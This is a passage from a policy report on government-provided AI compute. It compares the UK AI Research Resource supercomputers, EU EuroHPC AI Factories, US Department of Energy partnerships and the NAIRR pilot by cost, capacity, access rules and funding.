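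Delay can have an equally large effect. A minister at DSIT, then the UK's science and technology department, wrote to a parliamentary committee that the benefits of the department's programmes are often indirect and can take decades to appear. At a discount rate of 3.5% a year, £6 that arrives in 20 years is worth about £3 today. If the estimate ignored both the delay and the work that would have happened anyway, the true return would be about £1.50.

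Forecasts of AI's effect on the economy have also proved unreliable. In *UK AI growth figure of £400bn came from a Google report*, Stan (2026) writes that the UK's AI minister traced the government's £400 billion growth figure to a report commissioned by Google. The government now expects a gain of £120 billion by 2030, 70% less. That forecast covers the whole economy, so it doesn't directly undermine the £6 figure, but a cut of the same size would reduce £6 to £1.80.

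The return stays above £1 unless several of these corrections apply together, so the estimate gives the premise some support. The estimate could also be too low, because national studies usually leave out benefits to other countries and it is hard to put a monetary value on a safety problem that researchers find before it does harm.

The estimate is much less useful for deciding how to spend the money. A government could spend the same £1 on salaries or datasets, which may also return several pounds. The two ratios probably aren't comparable, since the studies may define costs differently. If they were, ARCHER2's £8.30 would be an argument for buying another general scientific supercomputer instead of more AI chips. An average return also doesn't show what the next machine would add, because the first machine serves the best projects and later machines may serve weaker ones.

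### What governments want the compute for

Governments usually give several reasons for buying compute, and these don't all call for the same users or machines. In its response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, the UK government said it wanted enough capacity for scientific discoveries "that will drive productivity and growth throughout the economy". A contract notice on BidStats' *Monitoring and Evaluation of the AI Research Resource* page lists AIRR's goals as greater scientific output, a skilled workforce, wider use of AI and safer AI. Ministers and suppliers also talk about independence from foreign companies.

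A government that provides computing for science has to serve many disciplines. techUK's *Compute infrastructure and the AI Opportunities Action Plan* warned that some pioneering research neither needs nor suits the hardware that AI developers prefer. On Isambard-AI, for example, simulations that use 64 bits per value can reach only a little over 1% of the machine's advertised 8-bit speed. A country that cares most about science might therefore buy several different machines instead of the largest one it could afford.

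If the aim is economic growth, start-ups and other businesses are the natural recipients. They need compute at short notice, and once they have a product they need it mainly for inference. Commercial clouds already provide this, so a voucher may work better than a supercomputer. But if part of the reason for public compute is that companies don't publish enough, giving it to start-ups that keep their results secret recreates the problem at public expense. A government can still justify doing so as industrial policy, but not as a way to produce open research.

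Independence from foreign suppliers has become a more prominent motive. In 2026 Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its strongest models, from all customers within days of release. Hazell (2026), who works for the centre that runs Isambard-AI, calls this a warning shot in *UK Sovereign AI*. *'Resilience or reliance'* (Koopman, 2026) reports that British technology executives asked the government in September 2026 to commit more than £20 billion to sovereign AI infrastructure. The government had already planned to spend a little over £1 billion on expanding AIRR.

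But a British supercomputer wouldn't have restored access to either of Anthropic's models, because Anthropic holds the weights. To keep services running after such a shutdown, the country would need a good open-weight or domestic model and enough chips to run it for everyone who relied on those services. That would take a large inference system that works every day, so a research machine that closes for upgrades or spends three months on one training run would be a poor substitute. A British machine would also still depend on foreign chip suppliers, as Isambard-AI does on Nvidia.

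Checking companies in the public interest requires independent users and access to models more than it requires a huge machine. *Deep Ignorance* shows how much researchers can learn with tens of thousands of GPU-hours. Ferguson and colleagues note that the US government's 2025 AI Action Plan recommends investing in interpretability and better ways to evaluate models, alongside AI for science. In evidence to the UK's *Future of compute review*, a group of AI governance experts argued that compute policy should help the country govern AI as well as develop it, because rapid progress based on large amounts of compute brings risks that the government must manage. Public compute can add to those risks if it mainly helps people build more capable models, so the aim of managing them supports reserving compute time for safety research, but not giving everyone more compute.

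To pursue all these aims at once, a government must either buy different kinds of capacity or decide whose jobs run first. The UK has partly put off that decision. techUK notes that the government's compute roadmap takes no position on whether to prioritise training or inference, and that AIRR will combine purpose-built supercomputers with cloud services. This mix can serve more kinds of users than a single machine. But when the machines are full, allocation rules will determine whether a safety experiment runs before a start-up's product work.

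## Supercomputers that governments own

A government that owns a supercomputer can decide whose jobs run first when the machine is full. It can also set the security rules and knows most of the cost in advance, but it has to deal with ageing chips, slow purchasing and a large electricity bill. The UK has so far paid for its AI supercomputers alone, while EU countries share the cost of theirs with the Union. The United States has started to share new machines with the companies that supply them.

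### What an owner gains

A government that owns a supercomputer can decide who uses it without running it. Under DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026), a notice seeking a site for the next AIRR supercomputer, the host will run the site and the department will decide who may use the computer. An owner can also change its priorities quickly, while a customer who rents chips can do so only if the contract allows it. In DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), the government planned to use AIRR in emergencies such as public health threats, and promised the AI Security Institute dedicated time on it.

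The owner also controls security, by choosing who may enter the building, who administers the system and how they keep one user's data away from another's. This control matters most for secret work, such as the nuclear weapons simulations that the US Department of Energy runs on its own machine, El Capitan. But ownership alone doesn't make a computer secure. The UK notice includes a question on whether hosts hold recognised security certificates or have a credible plan to get them by December 2028. The first part of the machine is due to open early that year, so researchers could be using it for months before its host has every certificate.

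The third advantage is a predictable price. The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* puts the investment in the first two AIRR clusters at about £350 million by 2030. Between them they have 6,472 chips. If every chip worked without a break for five years, the cost would be:

£350 million ÷ (6,472 chips × 43,800 hours) ≈ £1.23 per chip-hour

If the chips were busy only 60% of the time, each useful hour would cost about £2.06. EngGPT2's developers assumed a price of €2 an hour, or roughly £1.73, so owning these machines is cheaper than renting at that price only if they are busy more than about 70% of the time. The comparison is rough because it treats the two clusters' chips as equally good, and the £350 million may leave out some running costs or include later upgrades. Still, it explains why operators of public machines care so much about keeping them busy.

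### What an owner has to put up with

A government that buys a supercomputer fixes its chips as well as its price. If each chip's performance keeps growing 1.6 times a year, the rate that Pilz and colleagues found, new chips are ten times as fast as those in a five-year-old machine. The old machine can still do everything it did when new, but it uses more electricity for each calculation than a new one does and can't run some newer models efficiently. Summit, the fastest AI supercomputer of 2019, closed in 2024.

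Governments often buy many machines at around the same time and don't plan for their replacement. In July 2025, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology warned of a "cliff-edge" because most of the country's public research systems would reach the end of their lives within 18 months. It promised regular replacement and funding over several years.

According to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*, a system of Isambard-AI's size usually takes three to five years from funding to opening. If the buyer chose its chips at the start, new chips would be four to ten times as fast by the time the machine opened. A government can avoid this by ordering chips that don't exist yet, but it then depends on the supplier to finish them. The US government took that risk with Aurora, a supercomputer due in 2018. Intel cancelled the original chip and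 delayed its replacement, and Aurora didn't fully open to researchers until 2025.

The next AIRR supercomputer will need 20–30 megawatts of electricity. At 30 megawatts, it would use about 263 gigawatt-hours a year, which would cost £53 million at an assumed price of 20p per kilowatt-hour. Five years of electricity at that rate would add more than a third to the £750 million the government plans to spend on building it.

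Efficient cooling lowers electricity bills. Isambard-AI pumps liquid through pipes beside the chips, and the University of Bristol reports that cooling adds only about 6% to the power the computer uses, compared with 90–100% for traditional air-cooled supercomputers. At those rates, a machine that needs 10 megawatts for computing would draw about 10.6 megawatts in total with Isambard-AI's system and at least 19 with air cooling.

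### The UK's first machines

AIRR began with two supercomputers. UKRI, the UK's main public research funder, announced the funding in *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource* when Michelle Donelan was science secretary, and promised at least a thirtyfold increase in the country's AI supercomputing capacity. The multiple was so large because the UK had so little capacity to begin with. Salmon puts the investment in this first stage at £250 million, and the £350 million figure covers a longer period.

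Isambard-AI, in Bristol, is the larger machine. It has 5,448 Nvidia chips in groups of four, and each group shares about 864 gigabytes of memory. Its builders avoided a long construction project by putting the computer in a modular data centre that looks like four large shipping containers. The government confirmed the funding in late 2023, the first users started on a small early system in late 2024, and the full machine opened to users in August 2025.

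Dawn, in Cambridge, had 1,024 Intel chips and offered limited early access to about 400 of them in July 2024. The UK's AI minister gave these numbers in a written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), and confirmed that neither machine had gained any chips between AIRR's launch in July 2025 and April 2026.

The first expansion came in June 2026, when Cambridge opened Zenith. The UK government's *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful* (2026) had announced £36 million for it that January. This was far less than the £250 million for the first stage, and it shows how much more computing power the same money bought a few years later. The University of Cambridge's *Zenith* describes 18 months of work by its computing team, so the project took much longer than the five months between announcement and launch.

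Zenith uses AMD's MI355X chips, so AIRR has now bought AI chips from three companies. This makes the country less dependent on Nvidia and gives it more bargaining power. But researchers have to adapt and test software they wrote for another company's chips, which takes time. AMD and Dell, which supplied the machine, also worked with the university to set up a laboratory where organisations can try out AI systems (PCR, *AMD, Dell and Cambridge Uni unveil AI Lab*, 2026). A supplier benefits from such a laboratory because people who learn on its chips may later buy them.

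It isn't clear whether Zenith adds to Dawn or replaces it. The UK government's *AI Research Resource* page now lists only Isambard-AI and Zenith, and HTN, a health technology news site, describes Zenith as Dawn's replacement. But DSIT's July 2026 notice still listed Dawn as part of AIRR and called Zenith "further capacity". If Dawn has left AIRR, it was a full member for only about a year.

### The plan to grow twentyfold

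The government aims to raise AIRR's capacity from 21 AI exaFLOPS in 2025 to 420 by 2030, at a cost of more than £1 billion. The 2025 figure matches Isambard-AI's advertised 8-bit speed. If the government counts new machines the same way, 420 AI exaFLOPS would equal the capacity of 20 Isambard-AIs, or about 109,000 of the chips it uses. That is a little over half as many chips as xAI had at a single site in March 2025, and AIRR would spread them over several machines and a cloud service.

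By late 2026, AIRR had reached perhaps a tenth of its target. Isambard-AI supplied 21 AI exaFLOPS. Dawn had fewer than a fifth as many chips, and each was slower, so it could supply at most about 4. Six times Dawn's 4 plus Isambard-AI's 21 gives an upper limit of about 45. This would be good progress for one year, since the plan needs growth of only about 1.8 times annually, but the next AIRR supercomputer won't open until 2028.

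Most of the money is now earmarked. The table also includes the new national supercomputer in Edinburgh, which is separate from AIRR and will run mainly scientific simulations, but also AI.

| Project | Budget | What the money covers | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zenith, Cambridge | £36 million | Sixfold increase in Cambridge's AIRR capacity | Opened June 2026 |
| AIRR cloud service | about £250 million with VAT | Rented computing | Until March 2030 |
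| Next AIRR supercomputer, site not chosen by July 2026 | £750 million | Chips, other equipment and data centre | Early 2028, then 2029/30 |
| National supercomputer, Edinburgh | up to £750 million | Construction and five years of operation | 2027 |

The cloud figure is an early estimate from Find a Tender, the government's procurement site. The three AIRR items total about £1.04 billion, so they must deliver nearly all of the planned growth unless ministers provide more money.

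The two £750 million budgets cover different costs. The National Audit Office's *DSIT’s investment in research infrastructure* (2026) explains that the Edinburgh figure includes a reserve for unexpected costs and five years of operation. The AIRR figure covers only construction, and according to DSIT's notice, an extra budget may be added for running costs. The AIRR machine will therefore probably cost much more over its lifetime than the one in Edinburgh.

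DSIT also plans to build the AIRR machine differently from Isambard-AI, combining ordinary AI chips with several blocks of hardware made specially for inference. It has set aside £150 million for new kinds of inference chip, which it will buy through an advance market commitment, a promise to purchase a product that suppliers are still developing. Another £250 million will pay for more specialised hardware. The remaining £350 million, less than half the budget, has to cover both the data centre and chips from established suppliers, the kind used to train large models.

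This is a reasonable choice if researchers mostly want to run models. Testing a large open-weight model or using AI agents in an experiment is inference, and many more people do that than train a model from scratch. But the choice makes a target in exaFLOPS less meaningful, because arithmetic speed matters less for inference. AIRR could grow twentyfold in exaFLOPS while its capacity for training grew much less.

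The 30-megawatt power supply may also be too small for the UK to reach its target of 420 AI exaFLOPS. Colossus used about 1.5 kilowatts for each chip, including cooling and other equipment. At that rate, 30 megawatts would run 20,000 chips, or about 77 AI exaFLOPS at Isambard-AI's advertised speed per chip. The UK needs at least another 375. Unless the cloud service supplies most of the growth, the new machine would have to perform several times as many calculations per watt as Colossus. Newer chips will provide part of that improvement. The government could also get closer to the target by quoting speeds at 4 bits instead of 8, which roughly doubles the figure on many recent chips but helps inference more than training.

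Politics may delay the plan further. A previous prime minister announced the £750 million machine in June 2026, and the following month his successor's administration broke up DSIT. Saran (2026) reports in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* that the change put ministers under pressure to explain how they would fund AI and science. DSIT was still asking for potential hosts at the end of July, and its notice didn't commit the government to funding any of them.

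Edinburgh's new supercomputer shows how changing plans can disrupt researchers' access to computing. Salmon recalls long arguments between the Labour government and its Conservative predecessor over whether anyone had set aside the money for it. The machine is meant to replace ARCHER2, which began a planned five-year life in 2021, according to London Economics' *The scientific and economic impacts of ARCHER2, the UK’s national supercomputer* (2026). That period ends in 2026, but the new machine isn't due until 2027, so ARCHER2's users will have to rely on ageing equipment for longer than planned or go without for a time.

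### What the first evaluation of AIRR found

In November 2026, the government published an evaluation of AIRR by London Economics. The contract cost £265,223.81 and ran from February 2025 to March 2026, according to Contracts Finder. The evaluators had to find out whether AIRR had met its aims, and what had gone well or badly in setting it up. They examined how the programme was built and run in its first stage, and surveyed its users.

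The evaluators judged the first stage a clear success and called the speed of the set-up "remarkable" by the standards of government infrastructure. The speed is probably their most reliable finding, because anyone can check the dates. Isambard-AI opened in about half the usual time. This mattered because a machine with 2023 chips would have been far less useful if it had opened in 2028.

The evidence on results is weaker. About two-fifths of users credited AIRR with new innovations, products or services, but that category is broad enough to include both software used by one laboratory and a medical test sold to hospitals. Most users also had little time to produce anything. The full Isambard-AI opened in August 2025 and the evaluators' contract ended the following March, so users of the complete machine had at most about eight months. Many of the innovations were presumably prototypes or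 research methods, some of which will come to nothing.

A survey of users can't show what would have happened without AIRR. It also leaves out researchers whose applications were rejected and those who never applied because the process looked too difficult. The vast majority of users said the benefits of AIRR outweighed the time and resources they spent getting access. But they received the computing free, so their answers don't show whether the benefits outweighed what taxpayers spent. Users who hope to get more free computing time also have a reason to answer positively.

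The total of 414 university projects is a poor measure of how much computing AIRR delivered. By January 2026, the government had credited Dawn alone with more than 350 projects, although Dawn had fewer than a fifth as many chips as Isambard-AI. Some of these projects may have begun before AIRR's official launch. Even so, a small machine can support many small projects, and counting projects undervalues a machine that spends three months on a single difficult one.

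The early signs of strain that the evaluators saw come partly from researchers' growing needs and partly from the government's decision to admit more users. Its Sovereign AI fund now gives the start-ups it backs dedicated time on Isambard-AI.

Meanwhile, other countries and companies have kept building, and their newer machines have pushed existing ones down the Top500 ranking. In one year, Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th and Dawn from 92nd to 117th. The ranking measures 64-bit arithmetic, so it is a poor guide to their value for AI, but it shows how quickly newer machines overtake them. DSIT forecast that the Edinburgh machine would be among the top five "of today", meaning July 2025, so it will probably rank lower when it opens.

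The House of Lords Science and Technology Committee announced an inquiry into UK computing infrastructure on 23 November 2026 and will accept written evidence until 15 January 2027. According to Business Quarter's *Lords examine UK's AI computing capacity* (2026), the committee will ask whether the UK's main problem is a lack of machines or a lack of access to existing ones. The answer matters for AIRR because a new supercomputer takes years to build, whereas the government could change the rules for an existing one in weeks.

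### How EU countries share their machines

The EU buys supercomputers jointly with its member states through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC). For the most powerful machines, the EuroHPC regulation lets the EU pay up to half of the purchase and running costs. The host country, or a group of countries, pays the rest. The EU receives a share of the computing time that matches its share of the purchase cost, and EuroHPC gives this time to researchers and companies from all participating countries. The host country or group controls the remaining time.

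JUPITER, which opened in Germany in 2025, is the largest example. It has about 24,000 chips, more than four times as many as Isambard-AI, and they are the same type. It cost about €500 million, half paid by EuroHPC and half by the German federal and state governments. For its €250 million, Germany got a national centre with experienced staff and the equivalent of about 12,000 chips for its own users. Researchers in small countries can also apply for time on JUPITER, a machine their own governments could not justify buying. UK researchers can use European machines through the UK's membership of EuroHPC.

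Sharing also has drawbacks. EuroHPC must agree on what to buy with the host country and sometimes several other governments. A country that offers half the money has a strong claim to host the machine, even if electricity is cheaper elsewhere, and poorer countries may struggle to raise their half.

In 2024 the EU changed the regulation governing EuroHPC so that it could also buy supercomputers designed mainly for AI and fund services around them, such as user training, help with software and access to data. These AI Factories are supposed to attract start-ups and smaller companies that have never used a supercomputer. EuroHPC had selected 19 by October 2025. Some use existing or upgraded computers, and others are getting new ones.

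EuroHPC JU will own the new supercomputer at the Dutch AI factory, but a foundation set up by four Dutch organisations will manage it. EuroHPC asked bidders for a better ratio of performance to total cost of ownership than existing systems have. That cost includes electricity and maintenance as well as the purchase price, which should discourage suppliers from offering a machine that is cheap to buy but expensive to run.

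Sweden's Mimer AI Factory shows how long the process takes. EuroHPC chose the project in December 2024 but concluded the purchase only in April 2026, according to *Bull to deliver AI-optimised supercomputer for Mimer AI Factory* (2026) from NAISS, Sweden's national supercomputing organisation. NAISS expected the French supplier Bull to install the machine in Linköping later in 2026. This two-year schedule is similar to Isambard-AI's and shorter than the traditional three to five years. Most of the wait came before there was a contract with a supplier, which suggests that quicker decisions could save more time than quicker construction.

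The planned AI gigafactories are much larger. The European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for them in February 2025 and later proposed up to five, each with around 100,000 advanced chips. The existing regulation didn't cover such projects, so the EU amended it in January 2026. The Commission had proposed capping the EU's contribution at 17% of the capital cost of the computing equipment, with member states adding at least as much. Private investors would provide most of the rest.

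If computing time were divided in proportion to funding, a 34% public share would be about 34,000 chips at each site, more than JUPITER has. This could be a cheap way for governments to access very large machines. But the companies that paid for the other two-thirds would expect to sell their share of the time, mostly to commercial customers, and could object if a public project needed the whole machine for a long training run. They would also have to believe that European customers will pay enough to cover the investment. A gigafactory is therefore closer to a subsidised private data centre than to a larger AI Factory, and researchers' access will depend on the contract.

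### How the United States shares machines with companies

The US Department of Energy has owned many of the world's fastest supercomputers, including Summit, Aurora and El Capitan. They sit in national laboratories with large permanent staffs. Scientists from universities and companies can apply to use many of them, and university groups studying the safety of language models can apply to use some. But the department buys the machines mainly for its own work on energy, basic science and nuclear weapons, and they weren't designed for safety research groups.

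In November 2025, President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to start the Genesis Mission, which aims to speed up scientific discovery with AI. The mission is meant to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in one platform, where researchers can train models for science and use AI agents to plan and run experiments. This requires far more AI chips than the laboratories had, and the department has turned to companies to get them quickly.

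Lux, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, was one of the first machines under this approach. The department announced it in October 2025, with a planned start in early 2026, and called it the first example of a "new commonsense approach to computing partnerships", according to ExecutiveGov, a news site about US government contracting. AMD and its partners supply the machine and much of the capital, the department provides the site, and both sides use the computing power. ExecutiveGov lists fusion, quantum computing, new materials and the electricity grid among its uses. Lux uses the same type of AMD chip as Zenith, which the UK government bought outright.

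For Discovery, a larger machine for the same laboratory, the department chose AMD and the computer maker HPE through a traditional competition, and it expects delivery in 2028. The contrast suggests that the partnership saves about two years, although Discovery will also use newer chips that weren't ready in 2025. In return for that speed, the government gives up part of the computing time and some of the price pressure of competitive bidding.

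In a bigger partnership, Nvidia and Oracle plan to build Solstice, a machine with 100,000 Nvidia chips, at Argonne National Laboratory. Even if the companies kept half the computing time, public researchers would have the equivalent of 50,000 chips, about nine times as many as Isambard-AI has in total. So a government can get more computing by sharing a company's machine than by buying one it can afford alone.

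But the department loses some of the advantages of ownership. It can't freely move its jobs to the front of the queue if its partner has a right to half the hours. Secret work becomes harder when a company's staff and customers use the same system. The partner may also want to replace the chips, or leave, when its commercial plans change. These risks are manageable if the contract addresses them in advance, and they matter less for open research than for weapons work or tests of an unreleased model from one of the partner's competitors.

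### What a public machine can produce

Apertus, the Swiss model, is one of the best tests of what a publicly owned machine can do, because its developers released the weights, data methods and training records. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, from July 2024, is a close comparison because it has the same number of parameters as the larger version of Apertus and was trained on about the same amount of text. Meta used 7 million GPU-hours to train Llama, while Apertus took about 6 million.

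The Swiss team compared the models before the training that turns a model into an assistant. On a group of general language tests, Apertus averaged 67.5%, Llama 3.1 70B 67.3%, and Qwen2.5-72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, 69.8%. A public team had roughly matched Llama, a good company model, on these tests with similar compute, 14 months after Llama's release.

These tests mainly cover common sense and basic language understanding, on which many models score about the same. Apertus was further behind on harder tasks such as maths and coding, where companies had put a great deal of work into the later stages of training. By September 2025, Meta's model was no longer close to the frontier. OpenAI's GPT-5, released the month before, was far better than Apertus at reasoning and programming. Meta had used more than five times as much compute as the Swiss team to train its largest Llama 3.1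 model.

Part of the gap came from the team's own choices. They used only openly available text and removed material from websites whose owners had opted out of AI training, including text collected before the owner objected. About 40% of the data, which covered more than 1,000 languages, was not in English. A company that wanted the highest score on English tests would have chosen differently. A public body has good reasons to make these choices, since they produce a model that other researchers can inspect and that serves people companies often neglect.

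Alps, the public machine, has 10,752 chips of the type that trained Apertus. Using 4,096 of them for 90 days takes up less than a tenth of the hours those chips can provide in a year. Concentrating the work in three months is harder on other users, because more than a third of the machine is unavailable to them during that time. An owner can make its users wait if it thinks the model justifies the delay.

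## Compute that governments pool, rent or subsidise

A government can give researchers compute without buying a supercomputer. It can pool time on machines that public bodies already own, accept donations from companies, rent capacity from a cloud provider, or pay part of researchers' bills. The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) relies mainly on pooling and donations. The UK plans to supplement its own machines with a rented cloud service, and India subsidises people who rent chips from private companies.

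### What each method costs

Pooling is cheap to start because the chips are already running and someone already pays for the electricity. But it adds no chips, so any time given to AI researchers is taken from other users, such as climate scientists. The machines also stay where they are, so a pool spread over ten universities suits many small projects better than one large training run.

Donations cost a government little beyond staff, and can include things it couldn't easily buy, such as early access to a new chip. But the donor decides how much to give and for how long, so officials can't plan far ahead. A rented service is more dependable, but the government pays the full price. At the prices in the previous section, owning a machine is cheaper than renting only if its chips are busy more than about 70% of the time. Renting therefore suits a government that doesn't yet know how much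 its researchers will use.

With a subsidy, users pay part of the price, which gives them a reason not to waste compute hours. The charge also excludes anyone who can't afford it.

| Method | Cost to the government | Time to start | Security | Dependence on suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling public machines | Staff and a shared website | Months | Each centre has its own rules | Low until the chips need replacing |
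| Company donations | Mainly staff | Months | Donor runs the system | High, since the donor can stop |
| Rented cloud | Full price of the hours | Months, after a tender | Depends on the contract | Lower with several suppliers |
| Subsidised users | Part of the price | Months, after approving suppliers | Varies by supplier | Lower if users can switch |

Security is hardest to manage in a pool. A researcher with confidential medical records can't use whichever machine is available. NAIRR partly addresses this by including a separate secure system for statistical analysis of federal data.

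### How NAIRR began

Congress took the first step towards a national resource with the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which led to a task force. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of university computing, chaired it jointly with the White House science office. According to Science Gateways (2023), the task force's job was to assess whether the resource was feasible and propose a roadmap for setting it up and sustaining it. The work took 18 months.

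The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports that the estimate was based on recent costs of advanced computing, data, training and software. About $2.25 billion would pay for these resources, in instalments of $750 million every two years. Each instalment would cover equipment for six years, so that NAIRR always had some recent machines. An organisation to run NAIRR would cost another $55–65 million a year.

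Congress did not provide the money. In October 2023, President Biden instead ordered NSF to start a pilot within 90 days, according to NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*. The pilot opened in January 2024 and was due to last two years. NSF moved much faster than even the builders of Isambard-AI because it asked other agencies and companies what they could contribute rather than ordering a new supercomputer.

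### What the partners contribute

By the pilot's second anniversary, 13 federal agencies and 28 private contributors were working with NSF, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*. Most of the public machines belong to university computing centres that NSF already funded. The table lists chip counts from slides by the NAIRR Pilot (2025) and from its 2026 introduction for researchers. It also includes some of the companies' offers.

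| Contributor | What it offers |
|---|---|
| Texas Advanced Computing Center | 608 Nvidia H100-type chips on Vista |
| University of Illinois | 456 H100s on DeltaAI |
| San Diego Supercomputer Center | 136 H100s, and 42 servers with eight Intel AI chips each |
| Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center | 80 H100s and two Cerebras machines |
| Purdue University | 80 H100s |
| Indiana University | 360 older Nvidia A100s |
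| Nvidia | $30 million of computing and software over two years |
| Microsoft | $20 million of cloud credits |
| Voltage Park | 1 million H100 GPU-hours |
| Cerebras | Remote access to its own AI machines |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Credits for using their models |

The table lists 1,360 H100-type chips across five centres, a quarter as many chips as Isambard-AI has. These centres also serve scientists outside NAIRR, so the pilot gets only some of their computing time.

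The donations vary widely in size and usefulness. Voltage Park's *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025) describes the company's gift of a million GPU-hours, or about 114 chips running for a year. At €2 an hour, it would be worth €2 million. It would cover only a sixth of the Apertus run, but it is substantial for a safety researcher, since it could train nearly 90 models of the kind used in *Deep Ignorance*.

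Some contributions to the NAIRR pilot are not compute. *Broadening Access to AI Resources Through NAIRR Pilot* (Antypas, 2024), a set of meeting slides, lists datasets, software, teaching materials, help from experts and access to companies' closed models. Credits for a closed model let a researcher test its answers but not study its parameters. Using donated computing also costs the government money. *California Supercomputer Center Receives NSF Grant* (Smith, 2024) reports that NSF paid the San Diego centre to help research groups use Nvidia's cloud.

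### How a researcher gets time

Researchers based in the United States apply through the NAIRR pilot's website and pay nothing. UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research*, a guide for staff at the University of California, Riverside, describes a start-up allocation as the first step, which researchers use to test their code, measure how fast it runs and prepare a full proposal. This is sensible because a team new to a machine can easily ask for ten times too much time, or too little. Educators can also apply for resources for a class.

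The pilot then matches approved projects with suitable resources. The Riverside guide recommends the pilot for training jobs that need hundreds of H100 or A100 chips, and for work on unusual hardware from companies such as SambaNova and Groq. The companies' technical staff help allocate what their employers donate, according to NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025). These staff know their systems best, but their role also gives donors some influence over who uses the donated resources.

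NAIRR supported just over 400 research teams and educators in its first 18 months and about 900 in its first two and a half years, so it added them nearly twice as fast in the last year of that period. They came from all 50 states. The total includes both groups that trained models on many chips and teachers who needed accounts for a course, so it measures reach more than research. A May 2026 entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR)* (2026), counts more than 600 research projects and 6,000 students.

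### How the pilot compares with the plan

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that the pilot's initial resources had a combined speed of about 3.77 exaFLOP per second, equal to roughly 5,000 H100s. This was enough in principle to train some of the largest models that existed at the time, but no project could use it that way because the chips were of different types, in different places, and in use for other people's work.

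Much of that capacity may also have disappeared within a year. The Department of Energy's initial contribution included Summit, once the world's fastest supercomputer, with 27,648 older Nvidia chips. Nvidia advertised 125 trillion FLOP per second for each chip, which gives about 3.5 exaFLOP per second for the whole machine. Summit closed in 2024, and if CSET counted all of it, it had made up about nine-tenths of the total. The 1,360 newer chips in the table reach about 1.3 exaFLOP per second. Other machines and donations add to this, but the pilot quite possibly had less public compute in 2026 than when it opened, with more than twice as many users as in mid-2025.

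Companies' figures don't resolve the matter. Cerebras (2024) said it would offer up to 4 exaFLOPs by remote access, more than CSET's estimate for the whole pilot. Presumably Cerebras was either describing the maximum speed of a large system that researchers would use for short periods, or counting operations differently.

The task force's plan was much larger. Spending NAIRR's entire $2.25 billion on renting chips at an assumed $2.50 an hour would have bought 900 million GPU-hours, or 150 million a year, equal to about 17,000 chips running constantly for six years. The real number would have been lower, because chips cost more to rent in 2023 and the money also had to cover data, software and ordinary scientific computers. Even half that amount would have exceeded CSET's figure for the pilot, and the plan would have kept adding new machines.

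Nvidia and Microsoft together pledged $50 million for the pilot's first two years, about a fifteenth of the $750 million that the task force wanted for resources every two years. Companies tend to value their gifts at the price a customer would pay, which is more than the gifts cost to provide. The pilot showed that a government can connect researchers to existing resources cheaply and quickly, but it didn't test whether the task force's much larger system would have been worth the money.

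### The operations centre

On 1 September 2026, the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced that it would run a permanent operations centre for NAIRR with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The centre will build a single website for all the resources, coordinate the partners, train users and gradually take over the pilot's work. Frank Würthwein, director of the San Diego Supercomputer Center, will lead it.

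The budget is $35 million over five years, as Bruch (2026) confirms on San Diego's behalf in *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*. NSF had offered one award of up to $35 million for up to five years. Tech Brew's *A government resource for AI research will get a new operation center* mistakenly reports the figure as $35 million a year. The award works out to $7 million a year, compared with the $55–65 million that the task force wanted for a similar organisation.

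NSF's terms rule out paying the centre to acquire or operate the machines that researchers use, or to run competitions for new ones. A good website and helpful staff can let researchers, particularly first-time users, do more with the same machines. But NAIRR's capacity will depend on what agencies and companies choose to offer.

The centre's funding isn't secure either. An NSF spokesperson told FedScoop that the money comes from the agency's normal budget, so the centre competes for money with NSF's other work. NSF will review the centre's performance after two years and can then set new milestones. Continued funding depends on available money.

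### The CREATE AI Act

A law could give NAIRR a more stable basis. The House Science Committee approved an earlier version of the CREATE AI Act in September 2024 (Axios, 2024), but it never became law. On 25 June 2026 the committee approved a new version, H.R. 2385, by 29 votes to 0.

The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026) replaced the bill's text. It would require NSF's director to establish NAIRR permanently if the director decides that the pilot was successful, and would then let the director choose an outside organisation to run it. Researchers, teachers and students at US universities and nonprofits could apply, as could federal agencies and small businesses that have received federal funding. NAIRR would have to keep a free tier, but could charge some users for extra resources.

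The bill specifies no amount of funding. It requires NSF to seek donations and authorises other agencies to contribute, which is how the pilot already works. The bill would make NAIRR harder to abolish but not much larger. This may partly explain its unanimous support in committee, since members did not have to vote for $2.6 billion in spending.

LegiScan's *US HB2385* (2025) showed no further action by early September. Unless both the House and Senate pass the bill before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

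### State and regional hubs

NSF is also trying to expand compute without paying for it. *U.S. National Science Foundation State and Regional Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Hubs* (2026) offers about $100 million to groups of universities that raise the money for their own machines or cloud services. State governments, companies and charities can join these groups. Each hub would typically get $4–12 million over five years, and NSF expects to choose about ten per round, with no more than one per state or region.

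The federal money pays for coordination, technical staff and training. A hub with $10 million over five years would have $2 million a year, enough for perhaps ten engineers if each costs $200,000. This could be a good use of the money, because many universities can persuade a donor to pay for a named supercomputer but find it much harder to fund the people who help researchers use it.

The main weakness is that places with the least compute may also find it hardest to raise the money. NSF tries to reduce this problem by accepting groups from several states and offering planning grants. It also asks hubs to explain how they will serve smaller institutions and community colleges. But applicants must already have the computing they need or be acquiring it, so a state with a wealthy university or an interested governor has an advantage.

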